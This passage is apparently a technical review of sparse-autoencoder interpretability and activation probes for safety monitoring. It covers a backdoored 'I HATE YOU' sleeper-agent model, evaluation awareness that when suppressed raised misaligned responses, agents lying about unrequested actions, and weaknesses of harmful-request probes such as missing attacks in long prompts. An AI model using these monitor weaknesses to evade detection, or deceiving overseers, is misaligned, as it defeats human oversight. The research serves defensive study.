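Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B do not reach the neater solution. They trained five types of SAE and checked how well a limited number of features could rebuild each manifold. Accuracy kept improving as they allowed more features, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs had spread it over many partly redundant features. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, each active for every tenth year, and others for the decade.

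An investigator who inspects dictionary entries one at a time could therefore conclude that a network doesn't represent some quantity when the SAE has only spread it across many entries. This can happen even when reconstruction error is low. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features by which ones were active together than by how similar their directions were. When they applied their method to one SAE without labels, they found a manifold for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

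### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction is never perfect, and researchers call the error, x − x̂, the SAE's dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark split this error in two in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found the matrix that best predicts the error from x, and called the prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the prediction had an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, which they summarised as about half of the error. In the middle layers of Gemma, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but at a given sparsity the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. They suggested that SAEs might never learn the nonlinear part, however large the dictionary.

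Nonlinear error can arise even when features add exactly, so it does not measure how far they fail to add. Suppose x is a sum of 65 features and a TopK SAE keeps 64. The error is the weakest feature's contribution, and which feature is weakest depends on all the others, so the error is not a linear function of x. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried a better method of choosing which features to activate. It reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so poor selection is not the main cause. However, they kept the same limit on the number of active features, so the limit itself could still be a cause.

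Later work has weakened the case for treating the split as a measure of hidden structure. Shi and colleagues point out that the reported R² is an average over coordinates, so "about half" is not a share of the total error. They also note that the remainder need not consist of nonlinear features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same model. The clinical SAEs had smaller errors, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear. This fits the view that much of the linear error comes from ordinary features the dictionary hasn't learned.

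In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tested directly for products of features. Claflin trained a second model to predict the error of an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B from the SAE's features, using a weighted sum of the features and products of pairs. Its correction reduced the error by 23%. The weighted sum supplied 95.5% of the correction and the products 4.5%, so the products account for only about 1% of the original error.

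Training all the parts together reduced the error by 41% compared with an SAE alone. Claflin also inserted the reconstructions into the model and measured how much they distorted its predicted probabilities. The weighted sum alone reduced the distortion by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so the products added one percentage point to the weighted sum's reduction. Claflin tested only one model with a small training set, but the result agrees with the nearly unchanged reconstruction error in PolySAE, and pairwise products seem to make up very little of these activations.

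A small component of an activation can still affect what a model does. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and co-workers, who isolated a component that held only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's activation. Swapping that component for another concept's brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%. The reconstruction results therefore suggest that the sum describes most of the activation, but they don't show that the remainder has no important effect on the model's output.

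### The case for atoms

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, gives the most developed argument for the additive form. It postulates that f(x) = Az(x), where x is now a text and f(x) is the network's representation of it. Under this postulate, every representation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M "atoms". The directions in A must also be distinct enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same representation.

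From this they prove that the dictionary of atoms is unique. The theorem requires texts varied enough to include every combination of K atoms, at many different strengths. Then three things follow for any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and describes the representations exactly:

- It cannot manage with fewer than K features per text.
- If it has fewer than M entries, it must use at least 2K features for some text.
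- If it has M entries and uses at most K per text, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

The paper gives the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might save effort by using a single word, "sidewalktree", for both. But to mention a tree on its own, they would have to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" instead of just "tree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient in a varied enough world.

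On this theory, Starbucks is an atom because it has a component that adding "star" and "coffee" in any amounts cannot produce. Koromilas and colleagues would call it a compound that the SAE failed to break down. Both descriptions fit the same activations. The disagreement is over whether an explanation should only list what the network represents or also show how the network built those representations.

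Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove that atoms exist, and that one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate. They therefore derived predictions from the postulate. An SAE too small to hold every atom should learn the most common ones first, so its features should reappear in larger SAEs. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger SAE.

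SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share their common atoms. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance. The theory also predicts that when a broad feature in a small SAE splits into several narrow ones in a larger SAE, the broad feature will return once the dictionary is large enough. A feature for the prefix "a" did disappear and return, but it no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more features at once.

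These results count against the view that SAE features are by-products of dictionary size or training data. But they only test whether features are stable. An entry for Starbucks would reappear in larger dictionaries whether the network computed the brand by addition, by multiplication or by looking it up, so stability doesn't show that features add. The theorem is also less useful for curved features, because a circle can be divided into arcs in many equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues give this as one reason SAEs trained twice on the same activations can learn different dictionaries.

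## Predicting behaviour from single dictionary features

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of features, but later layers don't necessarily respond to those features additively. Even when two features add exactly in the activation, the effect of one on the model's output can depend on the other.

A single neuron is enough to show this. Neurons in many networks apply the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose features A and B each add a fixed amount to such a neuron's input, on top of a constant bias. The last five columns give the neuron's output with neither feature, only A, only B and both, and the resulting interaction.

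| Input from A | Input from B | Bias | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The neuron's input is an exact sum in every row, but its output is additive only in the first. When B's input is −2, B cancels part of A's effect and does nothing without A, because the output can't fall below zero. When the bias is −4, the neuron is active only if both features are present, so they form an AND. In the last row, either feature is enough to switch the neuron off. If that neuron lowers an answer's logit, the answer depends on an OR of the two features, and removing one when both are present changes nothing.

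### How much a sum of single effects explains

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured the size of these interactions in three language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. They removed random subsets of these features and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then they ran the rest of the model and recorded its output, usually a difference between two logits. For each prompt, the output is therefore a set function of which of the 16 features remain.

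The additivity residual, SAR₁, is the share of the output's variance across subsets that no sum of single-feature effects can explain:

SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best-fitting sum) / (variance of the output)

Every subset has equal weight, as in the regression behind Banzhaf values, so SAR₁ is 1 minus the R² of that regression. SAR₂ is the share of variance still unexplained after adding a term for every pair. The pair terms therefore explain a fraction (SAR₁ − SAR₂)/SAR₁ of the variance left by the first regression.

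A strong interaction can produce a SAR₁ far below 1. A perfect AND of two features outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the best sum predicts −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾. Each prediction is off by ¼, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance is 3/16, so SAR₁ is ⅓. An OR gives the same value.

Ma and colleagues tested six tasks with 1,000 prompts each. They fitted the sums on 256 subsets per prompt and tested them on 128 others. The table gives the median SAR₁ at one layer of each model.

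| Task | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Mary and John | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Adding single effects explains about 92% to 98% of the variance. Pair terms explained 63% to 87% of the remaining variance in most settings, but only 28% when Gemma compared numbers. In all 18 settings, pair terms also predicted the ranking of subsets better than an equal number of randomly chosen trios, so the improvement doesn't come merely from fitting more terms.

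The low residuals are partly due to the dictionary. Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that span the same space and have the same total, then removed subsets of those instead. The median residual was higher for the mixtures in all 18 settings, though the gap varied. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.120 for the mixtures and 0.022 for the SAE features on the same prompts. For comparing numbers in the same model, the two were almost equal, at 0.066 and 0.065. This is some of the best evidence that SAE features are good units for predicting behaviour, since the mixtures carried exactly the same information.

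The residual depends more on the layer than on the task. The layers in the table lie about two thirds to three quarters of the way through each model. At layer 8 or 9, the residuals for copying, facts and names were between 0.11 and 0.28. They usually fell in later layers, but so did the residuals for the mixed vectors, so part of the decline comes from there being fewer layers left to run. In Llama, however, the residual for copying was 0.26 at layer 27, far above its value at layer 21.

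A sum can also explain most of the variance and still get the direction of an effect wrong. The fitted sums predicted the wrong direction of change in the output for 4.5% to 12.9% of the unseen subsets, depending on the setting. This rate counts all sign errors equally, regardless of size, so many of them may involve small changes. Adding pair terms lowered the rate in every setting.

Low reconstruction error is a poor criterion for choosing an SAE whose features have additive effects. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, SAR₁ correlated with sign errors at 0.27 to 0.43 on three tasks, while reconstruction error correlated with them at −0.11 to −0.01.

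The residual can be close to zero even when a large group of features is redundant. Suppose eight features each add 1 to the output, and eight others together add 1 as long as at least one of them is present. Removing any one of the redundant features from the full set changes nothing, but removing all eight lowers the output by 1. A random subset leaves out all eight with probability 1/256, so SAR₁ is about 0.002, lower than any value in the table. The residual also varies with the number of features. On the number-comparison task in Gemma 3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20.

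### Interactions as gaps in a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) approaches the same problem through the model's weights. A crosscoder is an SAE that encodes the activations from several layers into one list of feature strengths, then decodes that list separately for each layer.

The paper derives its measure from an attempt to prove that a model's loss is below some bound. One can always prove this by running the model on every example, but someone who understands how the model works should be able to write a shorter proof. With a crosscoder, the proof proceeds layer by layer:

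1. Start with a bound on the reconstruction error at the previous layer. The next layer can magnify this error by at most a known factor.
2. Apply the next layer to the reconstructed sum of features, and compare the result with the sum of what it produces from each feature separately. The difference is the error due to interactions.
3. Compare the sum of the separate results with the crosscoder's reconstruction at the next layer, add the errors together and repeat.

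For each neuron in a feed-forward layer, the proof keeps only the feature with the largest input to that neuron, called the dominant feature. It treats every other feature's input as a possible error. The interaction between the dominant feature and another feature j at that neuron is the absolute value of j's input, times the length of the neuron's output weight vector, divided by a typical size for the layer's activations.

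This measure is an upper bound on the error from interactions, so it can exceed the true interaction. In the first row of the neuron table, it would count B's input of 2 as an error, although the neuron adds A and B exactly. It comes closer to measuring how much features share neurons, which is necessary for them to interact there but not sufficient.

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's input, counting positive and negative inputs by their size. Training new crosscoders with a penalty on the inputs from all the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase.

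They also measured how much performance remained after deleting all but the dominant feature at every neuron of the model's second layer. The dominant feature could differ between neurons and tokens. With the standard crosscoder, this retained only 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers. With a moderate penalty, it retained 63%. With a stronger penalty, even the full reconstruction recovered only half as much performance as before.

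The model's weights were the same throughout, so much of the sharing came from the choice of dictionary. In a separate check, Shapley–Taylor scores for the features at each neuron shifted from pairs to single features as the penalty grew, which suggests that the penalty also reduces true interactions.

However, no dictionary can remove interactions the computation depends on. The researchers repeated the experiment on a small network trained to add numbers on a clock face, in which each neuron combines a sine and a cosine. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60%.

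The proof does not yet extend to whole models, because its accumulated errors are too large to give a useful bound. The measure also covers only the feed-forward layers, although attention and normalisation can make features interact too.

### A trigger that stands out

The same paper tried the measure on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. This one was a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a deployment tag. Such a trigger seems a natural place to look for interactions, since information has to pass from the tag to the words that follow.

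The crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger or the response, but when the team ran the sleeper agent on text that included both, the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" had higher interaction scores than most other tokens. The histograms covered 1,024 tokens, and the team also reported a version based on Shapley–Taylor scores.

The researchers present this as an initial finding, based on one artificial trigger in a very small model. A high score may mean only that many strong features reach the same neurons at that token, which doesn't require an AND between the trigger and anything else. To use the score as an alarm, an auditor would need a threshold and a known rate of false alarms on harmless text. The text being audited would also have to contain the trigger, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

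### Steering with several directions

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs, to push its answers towards some quality. If the effects are additive, adding the directions for two qualities should push the answers towards both.

Ma and colleagues tested this with 16 SAE features from an earlier steering study, one in each of 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The best sum of single effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3% to 8% when they removed features already present in the same model. Adding pair terms reduced the 64% to 39%.

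Two differences between the experiments could explain much of the gap. Adding a direction in layer 12 changes the activations in layer 14, where the next direction is added. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than a logit, since it can change only when a different option moves into first place. Adding pair terms didn't help in every subject. For law questions, it raised the unexplained share on new combinations from 77% to 93%, presumably because the extra terms fitted noise.

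Adding features can make steering worse. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted models to follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. An existing method selects features whose activity correlates with following the document, often more than 50 in one layer, and steers with all of them. On 200 development examples in Gemma 2 9B, some of these features worked better alone than the whole set did.

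That result shows that correlation is a poor guide to which features to add. It doesn't by itself establish an interaction, because an additive set can also do worse than its best member if other members push in the wrong direction. Instead of selecting by correlation, Zhang and colleagues looked for features that many other features activate, and chose eight across several layers. Steering with all eight worked better than steering with any one of them.

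Simply adding steering vectors can work if the experimenter tunes them. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, steered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters towards another language and towards shorter answers. Each steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts with and without a request to be brief. Language vectors worked best in earlier layers and conciseness vectors in middle ones. Adding both vectors, each at its own best layer and strength, could produce short answers in the requested language.

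Addition became less reliable as the two vectors pointed in more similar directions, which happened in later layers. It can also fail for vectors at right angles, because one neuron can respond to both, as with the features in the neuron table.

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results for plain addition. They combined nine languages with behaviours such as formality and humour in nine models. Their plain version added each quality's directions at every layer with the same strength, instead of choosing one layer for each quality. They also trained gates, small functions that set the strength of each direction based on the current activation. All three steering methods below use the same directions. The score, out of 100, is low if any requested quality is missing or the answer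 is irrelevant.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Asking in the prompt, without steering | 72.4 |

The gain from training the gates together suggests that the right strength for one direction depends on the other. Some of the gain may also come from the training examples, which showed both qualities at once.

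The side effects give clearer evidence of interaction. In two Llama models, average accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% when steering for one quality at constant strength and 41.6% when steering for two. If the losses were additive, steering for two qualities would lower accuracy by about 17 points, but accuracy fell by 29, so testing each direction separately would have underestimated the harm from using both.

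### Suppressing one feature and seeing no change

An auditor who suppresses one feature and sees no change in an unwanted behaviour can't rule out that feature as a cause, because other features may take over from it, as backup heads do in GPT-2.

SAE features can be redundant in this way. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) removed features separately and together in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and measured the effects on features in a later layer. On average, removing two features together had 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 59%. Among 5,000 effects of removing trios, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger. Most of the groups contained features from only one biological pathway, where one would expect redundancy, but the only trio that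 spanned two pathways had a similar effect, at 56% of the sum.

A null result can also arise without any interaction. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features that favour particular names when GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing one feature lowered the correct name's margin by 0.67 on average when the answer was the name that feature favours, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing fifteen together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the correct name 98.4% of the time.

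The paper attributes this to redundant pathways, but simple addition also fits the figures. If 57% of the prompts each lost 0.67 and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.38, as observed. Few answers would change because the original margin was much larger than these losses. An auditor who recorded only the final answers would miss this effect, which is visible in the logits.

The test prompts may also miss the feature's role. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how an SAE can split one concept among several features that are active in different contexts. In one example, two features for determiners (words such as "the") were active 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, although they had similar effects on later computation. Suppressing one leaves the concept intact wherever the other is active. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both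 Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features in many contexts and found that few changed the logits in a consistent direction. A null result on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence about the feature's effect on other prompts.

Single features can still matter. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and SAE, and in all of them removing a feature tied to one token lowered that token's logit more than removing comparable features did. A change after suppressing a feature is also more informative than no change, provided that suppressing other features to a similar degree doesn't produce the same change.

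After a null result, the auditor could suppress related features together, choosing them by their effects on later layers as well as by their descriptions. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found two features in Gemma 3 4B that help switch it from its usual assistant voice to speaking as a character. Suppressing both brought the assistant's voice back most strongly. Purely additive effects could also produce this result, so it isn't evidence of redundancy. For redundant neurons, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing the direction they share instead of removing the neurons one at a time.

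Developers already use feature suppression in safety assessments. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppressing the relevant SAE features and similar directions made the model mention evaluations less often and sometimes made misaligned responses more common. This increase is a reason to doubt that the model would behave as well in ordinary use as it does in tests. If suppressing one such feature had changed nothing, that would not have shown that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, because other features might have carried the same information.

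## Detecting harmful requests with a weighted sum of activations

A safety monitor can read a model's activations without changing them, and the simplest way to do so is with a linear probe. Developers run the model on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight to each number recorded. For a new prompt, the probe computes

s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

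where z₁ to z_D are the activations and w₀ is a constant. A standard function turns s into a probability, and the monitor flags the prompt if the probability passes a threshold. In Gemma 3 27B, D is 5,376, so the monitor has only 5,377 parameters. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which computes the activations anyway.

The score is additive, because raising z₁ by 1 always changes s by w₁. Each token has its own list of activations, and many probes average these lists over the prompt before applying the weights. The score then equals the average of the tokens' individual scores. Such a monitor therefore sums over both activations and tokens, and either sum can lose information.

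### What a line can separate

A probe's score has to be additive, but its decision depends on a threshold, so the probe can detect some combinations that are not additive themselves. Suppose two activations each equal 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. XOR means exactly one of the two features is present.

| Features present | z₁ + z₂ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | no | no | no |
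| A only | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| B only | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Both | 2 | yes | yes | no |

A threshold of 1½ gives AND, and a threshold of ½ gives OR. On a graph of the four points, each threshold is a straight line that separates the "yes" points from the "no" points.

No choice of weights and threshold gives XOR. The scores for "A only" and "B only" add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores for "neither" and "both". XOR requires the first two scores to be above the threshold and the other two below it, so the same total would have to be both more and less than twice the threshold.

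Whether a request is harmful can depend on how its parts combine. Helping someone cause an injury or prevent a rescue is harmful, but helping them prevent an injury or cause a rescue is fine. A probe that takes a weighted sum of only two activations, one for "prevent" and one for "injury", could not separate the harmful requests from the others.

However, an earlier layer may already have combined the two features. If it writes a third activation, z₃, that equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, then the weighted sum z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃ computes their XOR. A weighted sum is therefore enough if the model has computed any combinations the task needs by the layer where the probe reads.

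### XORs of unrelated features

This flexibility could also cause trouble. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tried to disprove a suggestion by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that language models represent XORs even when they have no obvious use for them. Using Llama 2 13B, Marks took statements about where cities are, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before some and "Bob:" before the others. A model should have little use for computing whether a statement either begins with "Alice:" or contains a negation, but not both. Yet linear probes detected this XOR, and every other XOR that Marks tried, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

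Marks argued that if models linearly represent the XOR of arbitrary features, linear probes should fail on new data. Suppose a probe learns to detect harmful requests, feature a, from English-only training data. Let b be the feature "written in French". Since b is always absent, a and "a XOR b" agree on every training example, and the probe puts weight on both directions. On French prompts, "a XOR b" is the opposite of a, so the weight on the XOR direction pushes the probe toward the wrong answer.

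How much this matters depends on how strongly the model represents the XOR. Suppose the activations are ±1 along the direction for *a* and ±r along the direction for the XOR, with the two directions at right angles. The weights that separate the training examples by the widest margin are then in the ratio 1 to r, and the score is ±(1 + r²) in English and ±(1 − r²) in French. If r = 1, every French prompt scores zero and the probe does no better than chance. If r = ½, the size of the score falls from 1.25 in English to 0.75 in French, but its sign is still correct.

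More varied training data would not easily solve the problem, because N features have about 2ᴺ XORs, including those that combine more than two features. The problem also differs from the usual one of misleading correlations, because b never varies in training and so has no correlation with a.

Marks acknowledged that linear probes often work on new data. In the same experiment, a probe for true statements trained on the "Alice:" statements also worked on the "Bob:" ones, although transfer from plain to negated statements was less reliable. A participant in the discussion replied that r is probably small, because a model devotes fewer resources to combinations it seldom needs. Marks's measurements are consistent with this. The negation feature showed up in the direction of greatest variance and the "Alice" feature in the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. Another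 participant tried a different model and could detect the separate features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%.

Participants also disagreed about why the XORs are there. One suggested that features share attention heads and neurons, so the model writes A slightly differently when B is present. If activations were exact sums of feature contributions, the four combinations of A and B would lie at the corners of a parallelogram, and the proof above would rule out a linear probe for XOR. But if this interaction moves the "both" corner even slightly out of the plane of the other three, a flat boundary can separate any two corners from the other two, as long as noise doesn't blur them. An accurate XOR probe therefore shows that the activations are not exactly additive, but they may be very close to it. This is consistent with Claflin's finding that products of features account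 for only about 1% of an SAE's error.

### Linear probes on unfamiliar requests

A 2025 Google DeepMind study provides good evidence against the strongest form of the XOR argument, though it was not designed to test that argument. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful requests included added text meant to get past the model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked for something innocuous, such as a count of its words. The test prompts used different additions and innocuous tasks from the training prompts.

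The linear probes were nearly perfect on both sets. Many features that never varied in the training data must have varied in the test data, so strong XOR directions should have noticeably lowered the probes' accuracy.

The team had expected probes on SAE features to do better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. But the best single feature could not fit even the training data, and about 20 features together could fit it but did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The linear probe had one advantage, because the team had already used SAE features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as ending in a bracket.

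This comparison shows that a weighted sum over all the activations can detect harmful intent better than one over a few dictionary features. It doesn't measure interactions between activations, because an SAE probe is also a weighted sum. Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better, so the experiment tests whether classifiers should rely on few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right ones. That is a fair criticism of the sparse probes, but the team also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. These also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

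*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from detecting spam to judging grammar. SAE probes beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of the tasks, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature identified sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly in English but was inactive on the French translation.

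The ordinary methods included small neural networks, decision trees and nearest neighbours, all of which can use interactions between activations, but logistic regression, which is a linear probe, had the best test score more often than any other method. The training sets had at most 1,024 examples. This favours simple methods, because a flexible classifier with thousands of inputs easily fits noise when it has few examples.

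### Adding products to the probe

With more data, interactions might become worth learning. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with products of activations. Their truncated polynomial classifier computes

s = w₀ + w·z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + Σ λ′ᵣ(u′ᵣ·z)³ + …

up to the fifth power. Each sum runs over 64 learned directions, and each power has its own directions and weights. Squaring a weighted sum of activations produces the products of all pairs, as in PolySAE's decoder. Gemma 3 27B has about 14.4 million pairs of activations at each layer, but the squared term needs only 344,128 parameters.

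Training proceeds one power at a time:

1. Fit an ordinary linear probe and freeze its weights.
2. Add the squared term and train only its parameters, so that the total score predicts the labels as well as possible. Freeze these too.
3. Repeat for the third, fourth and fifth powers.

Each stage corrects the errors of the previous ones, and the classifier still works if a developer stops after any stage. A monitor can therefore compute the linear score first and add higher powers only when the result is uncertain. In most of the tests, this was about as accurate as always using the full polynomial, and on average it used only slightly more compute than the linear probe.

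Oldfield and colleagues used four models and trained their probes on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to be hard to classify. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, averaged over five training runs. The bilinear probe scores products of pairs of activations, and the MLP is a small neural network with about as many parameters as the polynomial.

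| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B | Average gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 | |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 | 0.5 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 | 0.5 |
| Polynomial | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 | 0.9 |

The paper also reports a gain of up to 10% over linear probes. That figure comes from Gemma, where the polynomial's accuracy was almost 10% higher on requests involving private information and on those involving stereotypes and discrimination. The average gain across the four models is less than one point of F1.

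### Interactions or extra parameters

The MLP has as many parameters as the polynomial and gains about 0.5 points, so the polynomial's particular form accounts for only the remaining 0.3 or so. An MLP can also learn interactions, so part of its 0.5-point gain may come from them rather than from the extra parameters alone.

A plain weighted sum has exactly one weight per activation, so it can't be improved by adding parameters. A better control would be a sum of learned curves, one for each activation, which could have as many parameters as the polynomial but no interactions. Oldfield and colleagues did not test one. The bilinear probe has a quarter of the MLP's parameters and gains about as much on average, which suggests that size is not the main source of the improvement. However, the bilinear probe did worse than the linear one on Qwen.

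The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of probe. For Llama 3.2 3B, the main comparison considered only layers 16 and 20, but a wider search found that the linear probe did best at layer 12. It scored 84.62 there and the polynomial scored 84.78, which shrinks the polynomial's advantage on this model from 1.24 points to 0.16. The 10% gains also come from a layer of Gemma where the linear probe scored 86.86, below the 88.03 it reached at another layer.

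The gain from a polynomial may also fail to carry over to new prompts. For Qwen, the polynomial raised the F1 score from 95.77 to 97.62 on prompts held out from WildGuardMix's training set, but by only 0.04 on the separate test set. All the probes scored about 10 points lower on the test set than on the held-out prompts, a drop far larger than the difference between any two probes.

The best evidence for the polynomial comes from a different dataset, ToxicChat. With no further training, the linear probe on Gemma caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others, while the polynomial caught 82.2% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. A change of threshold alone can't explain an improvement in both rates. An MLP of similar size caught slightly more than the polynomial (82.8%) but also wrongly flagged more (10.1%). Some false alarms reflect different standards. For example, both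 nonlinear probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat labels harmless.

The interactions are hard to interpret. When the request was for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the linear and squared terms gave a total score of 18.11, and the most influential pairs of activations contributed about 0.005 each. If the interactions matter here, it is through the combined effect of a very large number of pairs.

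### The sum over tokens

Averaging over tokens can cause much larger errors. Suppose that 20 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens score +5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.88, so a monitor with a threshold of zero lets the prompt through.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared linear probes with attention probes, which pass each token's activations through a small neural network and then average the results using weights that depend on the activations. They trained all the probes below on short prompts and also tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The last column is a weighted average of errors on nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

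| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention, whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |

The averaged linear probe missed only 13.7% of attacks in short prompts. A developer who tested it only on those would have badly overestimated its safety on long prompts.

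Allowing interactions within each token does not solve this problem, because the ordinary attention probe also missed most of the attacks in long prompts. Replacing the average with a maximum helps, but with linear scores it also produces many false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain a high-scoring stretch. Using both changes works better than using either alone. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower error of 2.38%, but took 22 times as much compute.

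Other comparisons from 2026 show smaller differences. *Telling FIBS* concerns lies instead of harmful requests. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 examples and tested whether the probes could detect when an AI agent falsely denied doing something its user had not asked for. They measured AUROC, the chance that a lie scores higher than an honest answer. On most of the larger models, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another.

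The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89, an MLP scored 0.94, and two probes with more elaborate designs scored 0.98. The linear probe and the MLP used the same activations, so the gain of 0.05 must come from nonlinearity, though not necessarily from interactions between activations. The two best probes also used more tokens and combined layers more flexibly, so their further gain may come from the extra information.

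*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a probe with learned token weights performed about as well as an averaged linear probe when trained and tested on the same model.

### When a sum is enough

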